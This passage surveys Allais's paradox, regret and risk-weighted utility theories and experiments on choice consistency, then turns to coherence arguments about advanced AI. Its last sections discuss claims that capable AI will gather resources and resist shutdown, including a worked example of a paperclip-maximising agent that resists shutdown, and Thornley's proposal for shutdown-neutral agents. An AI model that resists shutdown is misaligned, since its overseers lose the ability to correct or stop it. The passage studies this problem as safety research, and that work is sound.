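The agent cares only about getting more than the rejected lottery would have paid, and each lottery is drawn separately. A beats B in five of the nine possible pairs of draws, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five, so the agent's choices form a cycle. Like the cycle among the tuberculosis treatments, this one disappears on the larger space, for the same reason as Maurice's.

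Koch and colleagues restate Bikhchandani and Segal's result, showing that preferences between ordinary lotteries are guaranteed to be transitive for every possible relation between the draws only if what would have happened never affects the choice. The 2026 theorem therefore keeps the axioms but applies them to different objects, and the restrictions on behaviour come mainly from the utility function.

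### Whether attitudes to risk belong in the outcome

Some people may make Allais's choices even when they don't fear regret or disappointment. *Why MEU?*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, imagines someone near the end of life whose children will receive the prize from a draw held after the person's death. The children will never know about the draw, so nobody will feel regret or disappointment, but the person might still prefer the sure prize. The chapter suggests adding "incurred avoidable risk" to the description of the outcome in which the person refuses the sure prize and then loses.

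Buchak thinks that attitudes to risk do not belong in outcomes at all. On her account, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Risk and Rationality* explains, they concern whole gambles. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, therefore adds a risk function r to the usual probabilities and utilities. If x₁ is the worst outcome and xₙ the best, the value of a gamble is

u(x₁) + Σ r(P(xⱼ or better)) · (u(xⱼ) − u(xⱼ₋₁))

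where the sum runs from j = 2 to n. The agent starts with the worst outcome, which it is sure to equal or exceed, and adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it, so the agent is cautious.

Suppose that r(p) = p² and that nothing, one million and five million have utilities 0, 1 and 2:

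- 1A: 1.
- 1B: 0.99² · 1 + 0.10² · 1 ≈ 0.990.
- 2A: 0.11² · 1 ≈ 0.012.
- 2B: 0.10² · 2 = 0.020. (Both improvements, from nothing to one million and from there to five, have a 10% chance.)

The agent makes Allais's choices, whereas with r(p) = p it would have taken 1B, at 1.09.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. The method is to give utilities to outcomes together with the acts that produced them. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) sets out the calculation. For each result, take r of the chance of doing at least that well, subtract r of the chance of doing better, and divide by the probability of the result. Multiplying the old utility by this number gives the new one. For option 1B:

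| Result of 1B | Probability | Old utility | Multiplier | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.99 | 0 |
| $1M | 0.89 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| $5M | 0.10 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The ordinary average of the new utilities is 0.89 · 1.09 + 0.10 · 0.20 ≈ 0.990, the same as before. Under this description, the agent maximises expected utility.

Buchak argued in her book that no such method could work. If every outcome belongs to just one act, an observer can assign almost any probabilities and then choose utilities that fit. Rules strict enough to prevent this seemed to give inconsistent utilities when two results of a gamble were equally good, because it was unclear which should come first in the order. Pettigrew's method fixes the multipliers and treats equally good results as one. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that this answers her objection.

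She then raises a new one, which the table illustrates. Winning five million from 1B has a lower new utility than winning one million from it. The order of the results can also change with the zero point of the utility scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to each old utility doesn't change the agent's preferences between gambles, but the new utilities become 1.99, 2.18 and 0.30, so winning nothing now ranks above winning five million. If there is a fact about how the agent ranks these results, the new utilities can't represent it.

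Buchak also holds that utilities should attach to ends, whereas acts are means. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* answers that people already care about how results come about. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, it says that someone may reasonably think a death worse if they caused it. That is a good reason to include acts in the description of outcomes. But someone who thinks this way can say which death they find worse, and their answer doesn't depend on where we put zero.

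Pettigrew argues separately for the orthodox formula by treating the value of an act as an estimate of the utility it will bring. Buchak illustrates this argument with a fair coin and three options. A bet on heads and a bet on tails each pay 100 units of utility if they win and nothing if they lose, while not betting gives 50. An expected-utility maximiser values all three options at 50. An agent with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25 and not betting at 50. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first agent and 6,250 for the second.

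Buchak replies that the second agent has worse estimates but doesn't choose a worse option. She also notes that this way of measuring error penalises large mistakes more than proportionally. If we add up the plain errors instead, each agent is off by 100 in total.

We can't tell from choices between gambles which description is right, since both fit the same preferences. Redescribing the outcomes also doesn't protect this agent from Gustafsson's pump. The multipliers depend only on the odds and on how good the prizes are, so two plans with the same odds of the same prizes have the same value. Paying $100 to keep the original gamble is therefore worse, by the agent's own standards, than keeping it for free, whereas the agent with regret at least avoided a painful refusal by paying.

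### Leaving outcomes free and restricting utilities

Schwarz thinks much of this dispute is verbal. Economists want to derive regularities such as the law of demand, so they assume that people value goods the same way however they acquire them. Allais's choices count against that assumption. Philosophers usually want a general account of how to pursue goals with limited information, and have no reason to restrict the goals to goods or money.

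The philosophers' version predicts no behaviour by itself, because whatever someone does, their sole aim could have been to do exactly that. Schwarz accepts this. Predictions require further assumptions about what people want, and these are often easy to make. *Why MEU?* gives the example of players in the world chess tournament, who can safely be assumed to want to win. A theorist who needs more systematic predictions can keep the expected utility rule and restrict the utility function, as Pettigrew does for attitudes to risk.

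Mongin and Baccelli called this approach "utterly unpractical" for regret, but Koch and colleagues have since used it with Bell's function, at least for choices between two options.

Schwarz's approach weakens coherence arguments, though. If outcomes may include anything, we can't infer anything about an expected utility maximiser's behaviour without knowing what it wants, whether it is a person or an AI system. *Why MEU?* acknowledges a further drawback, that von Neumann and Morgenstern's way of measuring utility no longer works.

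The mother prefers to toss a coin for the treat. To measure how much she values giving it directly to Abigail, the method may require her to rank a lottery whose two outcomes are giving it directly to Abigail and giving it directly to Benjamin. But a lottery would allocate the treat by chance, so it could not produce either outcome. We can't expect her to have a sensible preference about something impossible. So either completeness fails, or most of the other axioms become implausible.

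The chapter considers Jeffrey's theory as a possible solution, because it uses propositions instead of von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. The mother can consider the proposition that she gives the treat directly to one child or the other, without specifying which, and this involves no impossible lottery. But she can't choose to make that proposition true without choosing a child. Preferences of this kind are even harder to observe in choices than preferences between lotteries.

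## What experiments show about regret and choice over time

The arguments so far rest on the assumptions that many people make Allais's choices, often out of regret, and that they might stand by those choices after hearing the case against them. Economists and psychologists have tested these assumptions. Experiments can show how people choose and what they endorse on reflection, but not what is rational. However many or few people make Allais's choices, Savage could still call them a mistake and Allais could still say that a prudent person may make them.

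### How often people make Allais's choices

For years the best-known evidence came from a 1979 paper by Kahneman and Tversky. They asked students to choose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for sure and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The students also chose between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. The prizes were imaginary. About 59% of the students made Allais's pair of choices, according to Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, who reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies. (They had to reconstruct the figure from published percentages, which imply that minus three students made the opposite pair.)

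Most choices in the pooled data fit expected utility, and Blavatskyy and colleagues call the paradox fragile. The frequency of Allais's pair depends heavily on the design, as a few of the experiments they list show. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested a representative sample of the Dutch public, John Conlisk tested students, and Blavatskyy ran his own experiment. The "opposite pair" means taking the gamble in the first choice and the safer option in the second, which also violates independence.

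| Experiment | People | Top prize (2010 dollars) | Allais's pair | Opposite pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huck and Müller | 401 | $5.7 million, imaginary | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller | 501 | $28, imaginary | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| Huck and Müller | 524 | $28, real | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Conlisk, ordinary lotteries | 236 | $8.8 million, imaginary | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, lotteries in stages | 212 | $8.8 million, imaginary | 10.8% | 17.0% |
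| Blavatskyy | 70 | $34, real | 4.3% | 44.3% |

The size of the prizes seems to matter more than whether the money is real. In the Dutch sample, cutting the prizes from millions to $28 roughly halved the share of people making Allais's choices, while actually paying the $28 made little difference. Across all the experiments, the regression estimates imply that making a prize ten times as large raises that share by about 11 percentage points with real money and about 4 with imaginary money.

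The way lotteries are described also affects whether people make Allais's choices. Conlisk's students mostly stopped making them when he described the lotteries in stages instead of listing the final probabilities. In an experiment by Paul Carlin, the share making these choices fell from 41.5% to 14.1% when he described the chances as frequencies. A person who chooses differently when the same odds are presented in stages violates the principle of compound lotteries. Mongin identified violations of this principle as an overlooked possible cause of Allais's paradox.

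Blavatskyy's experiment differs from the others in how the gamble splits the probability it takes from the middle prize. Allais's gamble trades an 11% chance of the middle prize for a 10% chance of the top prize and a 1% chance of nothing. Blavatskyy's trades a 50% chance of the middle prize for a 25% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst. When the split is even, the opposite pair of choices is often more common than Allais's.

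Economists also disagree about how often people show the common-ratio effect, the reversal that Kahneman and Tversky found with prizes of $3,000 and $4,000. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues argued that people choose partly at random, which can distort tests based on pairs of choices. They asked people to value the lotteries instead, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that tests based on valuations are biased. They propose a stricter test based on paired choices, and find with existing data that the effect is very common.

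These results do little to undermine Allais's own view, because he deliberately chose prizes that were huge compared with the player's wealth. He expected the chances in a prospect to complement one another most strongly when the prizes were that large. The results count more against theories that predict his pattern in every risky choice. The opposite pair of choices is especially hard to explain by certainty or regret, because the person first turns down a guaranteed prize and then chooses the safer gamble when neither option is guaranteed.

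### Changing how the payoffs line up

Experimenters can test regret theory by changing which payoffs fall in the same state while keeping each lottery's odds the same. The following pair of lotteries appears in Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, who adapted it from a 1992 experiment by Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
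|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first has better odds. In the last column, however, someone who chose the first lottery gets nothing and misses the €30 that the second would have paid. Regret theory's formula favours the second lottery if utility equals the amount in euros and Q(x) = x³. In a 1992 experiment with prizes of £10 and £3, 42% of 90 subjects chose the second lottery.

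Herweg and colleagues gave 237 people two problems of this kind, and 52% chose the worse lottery at least once. Another 112 people saw the same lotteries with each one's payoffs listed in increasing order and no indication of which payoffs would occur together, and none of them chose the worse lottery. Regret would explain the difference, but so would the ordered lists, which make the better lottery much easier to spot.

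In 1993, Starmer and Sugden identified another problem, called event-splitting. Suppose one option pays $8 on tickets 1–30 and the other pays $12 on 20 tickets. If those 20 are tickets 31–50, the $8 appears in one column of the table. If they are tickets 1–20, the $8 appears in two columns, one for tickets 1–20 and one for tickets 21–30. People tend to find a prize more attractive when it appears in two columns, even though its total probability is the same. Starmer and Sugden found that much of what had looked like regret came from this effect.

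The question returned with salience theory, which holds that people pay most attention to states where the payoffs contrast sharply. Several recent experiments seemed to show that such contrasts affect choices. *Salience or event-splitting?* (Loewenfeld and Zheng, 2025) re-examined two of the main designs, one based on Allais's problem, and found no consistent effect of how the payoffs lined up across states after controlling for event-splitting.

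Some people may still be sensitive to how the options' payoffs line up. *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026) reports experiments in which this affected choices, but in the opposite direction to what regret and salience theory predict. Overall, subjects chose as if a large gap between payoffs counted for less than the smaller gaps that make it up, taken together. A sensitive minority accounted for the pattern.

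### Whether people expect to find out

A more direct way to test for regret is to change what people will learn afterwards. In the 1990s the psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues offered people a riskier and a safer gamble of roughly equal appeal. Everyone would learn the result of the gamble they chose. Some would also learn the result of the riskier gamble even if they didn't choose it, and others would learn the result of the safer gamble even if they didn't choose it. People tended to choose the gamble whose result they would learn anyway, which spared them from finding out that the other would have paid more. The odds and prizes were the same for both groups, so expected utility over money can't explain the difference in their choices.

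What people notice also affects how much regret they feel. In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues highlighted some of the options that people had passed up and found that this reliably increased their regret, though highlighting more options weakened the effect. This suggests that anticipated regret is real but depends on what someone expects to learn and think about, which regret theory's formula leaves out.

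Allais's choices also have explanations other than regret. Stecher and two co-authors (2020) tested whether people are drawn to certainty or dislike the prospect of getting nothing. Their laboratory experiments supported the second explanation, and they describe the evidence for the first as weak to nonexistent. A low utility for $0 couldn't produce Allais's pair of choices by itself, so this dislike has to be something more.

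### Looking for cycles

Cycles are regret theory's most distinctive prediction. In 1991 Loomes, Starmer and Sugden asked people to make pairwise choices among sets of three lotteries. Cycles in the direction predicted by regret theory were more common than cycles in the other direction, whereas random mistakes should produce both equally. The same imbalance appeared in later experiments. In follow-up work, Starmer and Sugden still thought regret was the best explanation, but they found small changes in the display could weaken the effect. Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, reanalysed their data and attributed this sensitivity to event-splitting.

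Those experiments used the same lotteries for everyone, although regret theory may predict a cycle for one person and not for another. In *A tailor-made test of intransitive choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) therefore measured each person's preferences first and built lotteries for that person. This should have made cycles easier to find, but few appeared, and those few may have been random errors. Prospect theory predicted the choices better. In that theory, the value of one result can depend on the other results of the same option, but preferences don't form cycles.

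Herweg and colleagues reused two of the 1991 sets. At least one cycle appeared in the choices of 28% of people when the payoffs were lined up or their alignment was described in words, compared with 45% when the alignment was hidden. Regret theory does not predict more cycles when the alignment is hidden. These figures count cycles in both directions, and someone choosing at random would produce at least one cycle 44% of the time.

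The evidence therefore counts against regret theory as a general account of choice, particularly its claim that people compare options state by state. It bears less on Bradley and Stefánsson's explanation of Allais's choices, in which people regret refusing a guarantee. A sure million pays the same on every ticket, so rearranging the tickets doesn't change what someone gives up by refusing it.

### Choosing before and after the draw

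Machina's and McClennen's agents keep to a plan after part of the risk has passed, while an agent that accepts separability may abandon it. To see which description fits people better, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, divided the common-ratio effect into four steps. Nobody can display the effect if they satisfy separability, the principle of compound lotteries and two further principles:

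- Timing independence: people who choose after the draw choose the same way as people who must commit themselves before it.
- Frame independence: people who commit to a plan choose the same way as people who pick between the two-stage lotteries that the plans amount to.

The experiment used real money and a design that didn't assume any of the principles. People who had to commit in advance chose differently from people who could wait for the draw, so timing independence failed.

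Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005) then tested separability by itself in *Are bygones bygones?*. Three groups faced the same choice after different histories, and they found no evidence that the history mattered. Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Contestants on the television show *Deal or No Deal* seem to take different risks depending on their earlier luck, but contestants with different histories also face different remaining choices.

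People in these experiments behave more like the person Bradley and Stefánsson describe than like Machina's or McClennen's agents. That person wants a sure prize whenever one is available, and so violates timing independence but not separability.

The results may depend on the probabilities involved, however. *When Allais meets Ulysses* gave the same people several versions of the common-ratio problem, with the uncertainty resolved at different times. The size of the probabilities was an important factor in whether people violated the principle of compound lotteries.

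### Whether people get pumped

Someone who switches after the draw can in theory be exploited, but none of these experiments involved an exploiter. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) argue that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people, or that they would fail to learn to avoid the harm if it did. They add that some useful rules of thumb produce incoherent choices. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied economists and found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs lost them money. That study concerned probabilities, though, so it provides little evidence about preferences like Allais's.

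Experimenters have turned people into money pumps. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who studied the preference reversals that Loomes and Sugden later tried to explain, found subjects who would trade in circles at a loss. One of Lichtenstein's subjects refused to change his preferences even after an interviewer explained how they could cost him money.

An experiment by Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren, which Blavatskyy and colleagues also reanalysed, comes closest to testing how being exploited affects people's answers to Allais's questions. Participants answered the questions before and after a session of arbitrage, which means profiting from someone's inconsistent choices by trading with them. For some the arbitrage was real, and for others it was only talk.

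| Group | People | Allais's pair before | Allais's pair after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arbitrage | 54 | 61.1% | 42.6% |
| Arbitrage as talk only | 61 | 55.7% | 37.7% |

Talking about arbitrage reduced Allais's choices about as much as carrying it out. So the money-pump argument persuades some people, but about two-fifths still made Allais's choices afterwards. The evidence doesn't affect a coherence argument that relies only on the possibility of a loss, but it gives little support to the practical claim that people with such preferences will soon lose their money or learn to be consistent.

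### Whether people stand by their choices

Savage changed his mind after laying out the prizes ticket by ticket. In 2010 Gilboa, who co-developed maxmin expected utility, proposed using this kind of reflection to test whether a choice is rational. Under this test, a choice is rational by a person's own standards if they understand which axiom it violates and still don't want to change it.

Slovic and Tversky had already tried something similar in 1974. They gave 29 people a written argument against their answers to Allais's problem. Those who had violated the sure-thing principle read an argument for Savage's position, and the others read one for Allais's. Violations were still the most common pattern afterwards. The sample was small and the prizes were imaginary, but Humphrey and Kruse, whom Herweg and colleagues discuss, later got a similar result with 147 people and real money. The violation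 rate was about 41% both before and after people read the arguments. At first the violations were split about equally between the two directions, but 50 of the 61 people who violated the principle at the end did so in Allais's direction.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They showed 110 people a set of rules in pictures, including independence and transitivity, and asked whether they wanted each rule to determine a choice for them or preferred to choose themselves. About 85% accepted the standard rules, but only about 10% accepted rules that gave the opposite choices. The subjects then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they could change the choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone. They changed the choices in 47% of conflicts and dropped the rule in only 13%.

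Those averages combine very different axioms:

| Accepted rule | Conflicts | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |

The first rule forbids changing one's choice between two options because a third, unchosen option has disappeared. People usually corrected their violations of this rule and of transitivity, but most didn't correct violations of independence.

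Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people. Those who had accepted independence changed their lottery choices in 31% of the cases where the choices conflicted with it. The rate was the same for those who had accepted the opposite rule, under which mixing two lotteries with a third reverses the preference between them. This suggests that some people were deferring to whatever rule they had accepted. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while those who scored above average did each about equally often.

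*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. People corrected their choices to fit the axiom more often than to fit its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, but the effect was smaller. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. If so, people who keep a choice that violates independence may not be rejecting the axiom.

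In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) let participants reconsider hypothetical choices that conflicted with expected utility. When participants saw the one-stage and two-stage versions of a problem together, they tended to revise their answers toward what the independence axiom requires.

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had made the axioms look too attractive by presenting them beside absurd rules and not suggesting why anyone might break an axiom. They removed the absurd rules and used lotteries in which people might break an axiom to avoid regret. They also let everyone revise their answers, including people who had initially rejected an axiom. They counted a violation as deliberate if the person kept violating the axiom and finally rejected it, and as a mistake if the person corrected the choices and finally accepted it.

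By this standard, 58 people deliberately violated branch independence, a condition closely related to the sure-thing principle, and 6 did so by mistake. For transitivity, the numbers were 30 and 11. Counting only people who had accepted transitivity at the start, however, deliberate violations were slightly less common than mistakes.

Even the deliberate violations are weak evidence for regret, because 83% of the clear violations of transitivity and 86% of those of branch independence were still deliberate in the group that couldn't see how the payoffs lined up.

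Most people, then, do not change their minds as Savage did when they reconsider Allais's choices. That supports Allais's claim that thoughtful people can make those choices, though some who kept them may not have followed the argument against them. The evidence is more mixed for regret theorists who defend cycles and menu-dependent preferences. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment people usually disowned both, but some of the added options were decoys, meant to make another option look better. Few people would defend a choice that depended on a decoy, but someone who expects to regret missing a real prize can at least give a reason for their choice.

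## What the arguments imply about capable AI agents

Philosophers mostly use money pumps to argue about what is rational, but some AI researchers use them to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Steve Omohundro made this prediction in 2007 and 2008, and the best-known version comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument is that an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will, in some situation, throw away something it values. A capable system won't do that, according to the argument, so it will act as if it maximised expected utility. Writers who accept this often add that the system will gather resources and resist attempts to shut it down, since both help with almost any goal.

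A prediction about which preferences capable AI agents will have needs different support from a claim about which preferences are rational. Even if Gustafsson is right that history-dependent preferences are irrational, developers might build an agent that has them.

### From sure losses to utility functions

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives his budget saves. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more lives for less money. If he can't save more lives by moving money around, an observer can describe him as putting a consistent price on a life, even if he has never thought of one himself (ignoring purchases too large to fit the budget neatly).

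For choices involving chance, Yudkowsky uses a version of Allais's problem and the scheme in which an agent pays a cent to move a switch and another to move it back. That scheme fails against an agent that looks ahead, but Gustafsson's later money pump works even against such an agent. Yudkowsky offers his examples as glimpses of deeper theorems, and says the real argument for expected utility is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. He also accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But a machine will still look coherent to people if its mistakes are too subtle for them to notice.

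Someone might take the sure million because they value the feeling of certainty. Broome and Hammond would both count that feeling as part of the outcome, so an AI system with something like regret could make Allais's choices and still maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky grants that people may value such feelings, but his claim that this falls outside expected utility theory is too strong. He sensibly warns against letting a minute of comfort outweigh millions of dollars or many lives.

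The switch scheme also assumes that the agent accepts the stated odds. An agent that thought moving the switch would change its chances might have a good reason to pay for both moves. But an exploiter needs only one source of chance whose odds the agent accepts, such as a quantum random number generator, and can build the offers around it. The argument that coherence requires independence therefore doesn't need people to agree on probabilities in general, which they rarely do outside a casino.

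### Three premises

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales breaks the prediction into three premises: money pumps support every axiom of expected utility, advanced AI will avoid such exploitation, and knowing that an AI maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do. He rejects all three as stated but thinks weaker versions may survive.

The first premise fails because nobody has a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would never accept any risk of C, however small, for the chance of A. It will pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. The penny buys some safety each time, so the agent suffers no sure loss, though its behaviour may seem odd. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might behave like this if it regarded infinite suffering as infinitely bad.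 It wouldn't be easy to exploit, either. If a stranger promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider that the stranger was probably lying and that the £100 might do more good elsewhere. Bales suggests that theorists could assume continuity to keep their models simple, or use models that do without it.

The case for the second premise is that developers and market competition will push AI systems toward competence, and exploitable agents seem incompetent. But competition hasn't removed exploitable preferences from companies. Their boards often decide by majority vote, and three directors with consistent preferences can produce a majority for X over Y, for Y over Z, and for Z over X. Bales infers that the harm from such preferences must be small or that voting has benefits that make up for it.

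Bales expects the same to be true of AI. To run a money pump, an exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and have something the agent wants. An exploiter who can't do this can still lie to the agent, threaten it, or trade on better information. The effort that developers put into making a system's preferences consistent could instead make it better at detecting lies or understanding markets. Bales concludes that AI systems will probably not become fully immune to exploitation, but he expects some pressure towards expected utility, especially in situations that a system often meets or where someone is likely to exploit it.

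This pressure depends on what the developers measure, which may not be what the agent values. Suppose a bank rewards a trading system for profit, and the system has something like regret. The system would sometimes pay to prevent a generous offer, as the regretful agent did earlier. Training would tend to remove that habit, even though the system was maximising expected utility. An incoherent preference that never cost the bank any money could survive training.

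Bales rejects the third premise most firmly because, as with Maurice's holidays, any behaviour is consistent under some description of the outcomes. Predicting anything also requires knowing something about the system's goals. Bales suggests looking for clues in current training methods, or arguing that successful agents are likely to have fairly simple goals.

### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in 2018 about a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h be a complete history of what the robot observes and does. Its utility function can be

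U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one its program selects, and 0 otherwise.

The robot is certain to score 1, and no other behaviour could score more, so it maximises expected utility. The same construction works for any program. Shah concluded that maximising expected utility doesn't by itself make a system goal-directed.

Unlike a robot that wants to twitch as often as possible, this robot has no reason to protect its power supply, because a history in which someone unplugs it after ten twitches also scores 1.

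*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's point and extends it to every object in the universe, since each maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the object actually causes. It adds, however, that if modelling something as an expected utility maximiser is a good idea, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to whoever uses the model. That seems right for ordinary cases. We don't need a utility function to predict the twitching robot, but "it wants to win" is a useful summary of a chess program's behaviour.

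Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, replied that coherence is a relation between an agent's behaviour and its actual preferences and beliefs. If an agent wants apples and keeps losing them through circular trades, an observer can't make it coherent by inventing a different goal for it.

Anyone predicting an agent's behaviour has to say what its preferences are about. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, makes this point in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) when answering a commenter. An agent that pays to trade ice cream flavours in a circle has a reason to stop if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades.

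Training gives some reason to expect agents that care about results. In reinforcement learning, developers reward an agent for what it achieves, and an agent that goes in circles achieves less. But this depends on what developers choose to reward, which no theorem settles. They could also reward conduct. For example, a trading system could make whatever trade a profit-maximising system would make, but skip any that would break the law. It would have consistent preferences, partly about its own actions, and might be nearly as profitable. Rewarding conduct is harder, though, because checking whether each trade was lawful takes longer than adding up the profits.

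A regretful agent falls between the hospital administrator and the twitching robot. It is coherent if its outcomes include the guarantees it refused, and an observer can still use its utility function to predict much of what it will choose and which offers it will pay to avoid.

Regret doesn't make an agent harmless either. This agent still prefers five million to one million, so it has ordinary reasons to want more money. Bales traces the worry about resources and survival to goals that are hard to satisfy and cover long periods and large areas, such as winning as many games of chess as possible anywhere. An agent could have such a goal with or without regret.

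### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley mainly argues that the theorems people cite for the prediction don't support it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Jeffrey and Bolker show when an observer can describe an agent as maximising expected utility, but they aren't about losses. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can suffer a sure loss, but only if its probabilities are inconsistent. Wald's complete class theorem is about strategies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms to losses, but they need further premises that may be false.

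Thornley focuses on completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. If they had been indifferent between the egg and the album, they would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. As before, an exploiter can use such a gap in preferences to take the dollar, by getting them to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone.

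An agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it turned down earlier. Once it has given up the egg with the dollar, it won't accept the egg without the dollar, so it keeps the album.

Thornley shows that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule excludes B only if B is worse than A. Taking C would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw the offers would not have given up A for a choice between two worse options.

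The rule is history-dependent: two agents may face the same choice between the album and the egg, but only the one that has given up the egg with the dollar must keep the album. The rule therefore violates decision-tree separability, which Gustafsson uses to argue that incomplete preferences are irrational. Thornley replies that the prediction about AI needs a different premise, that advanced systems will in fact ignore what they could have had earlier. He sees little reason to expect this, because remembering protects an agent and never requires it to act against its preferences.

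Some commenters on Thornley's post objected that the theorems he listed obviously concern coherence, whatever he called them. He answered that the label doesn't matter, because none of them states that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. Others thought he was attacking a claim that nobody made, since a powerful AI could violate an axiom in some trivial case that never comes up. He replied that he rejected even the weak claim that every such agent would lose something in some possible situation.

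A more serious objection is that the rule gradually makes an agent look as if it had complete preferences. After choosing the album over the egg with the dollar, it must treat the album as better than the plain egg. Each further choice may close another gap in its preferences. Thornley accepts this but says the process could take a very long time, or never finish, depending on which choices the agent faces.

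Chance causes another problem for the rule. Suppose an agent turns down $100 for a gamble it prefers, wins nothing, and is then offered $90. The rule seems to forbid accepting, because $90 is worse than the $100 the agent turned down. Thornley therefore limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing about an uncertain event in the meantime.

That limit matters for Allais's choices because the later offers in Gustafsson's pump come after a coin toss, when the restricted rule no longer applies. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so rejecting completeness weakens them too. But Thornley's rule would not be enough to protect an agent with Allais's preferences. The agent would have to remember past risks, as Machina's does, or keep to its plan, as McClennen's does.

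A final exchange concerns an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C. If offered A or C, it might take either. But suppose that after taking C, it could pay a penny to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It foresees that it would make both swaps and end up with A minus two pennies, so it takes A at once, even if that costs a penny. In effect, it pays to avoid extra options, as the regretful agent does. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that the agent never ends up with something worse than another option it could have had.

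### An agent that is neutral about shutdown

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) makes incomplete preferences a design goal. The proposed agent satisfies "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life until shutdown. It has preferences between lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

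Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips and can spend some of its resources on resisting shutdown. The numbers here are only an illustration:

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 99% | 5 | 10 |
| Resist shutdown | 1% | 4 | 9 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 0.01 · 4 + 0.99 · 9 = 8.95 paperclips on average, while allowing shutdown yields 0.99 · 5 + 0.01 · 10 = 5.05. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. It doesn't resist, because allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in either case.

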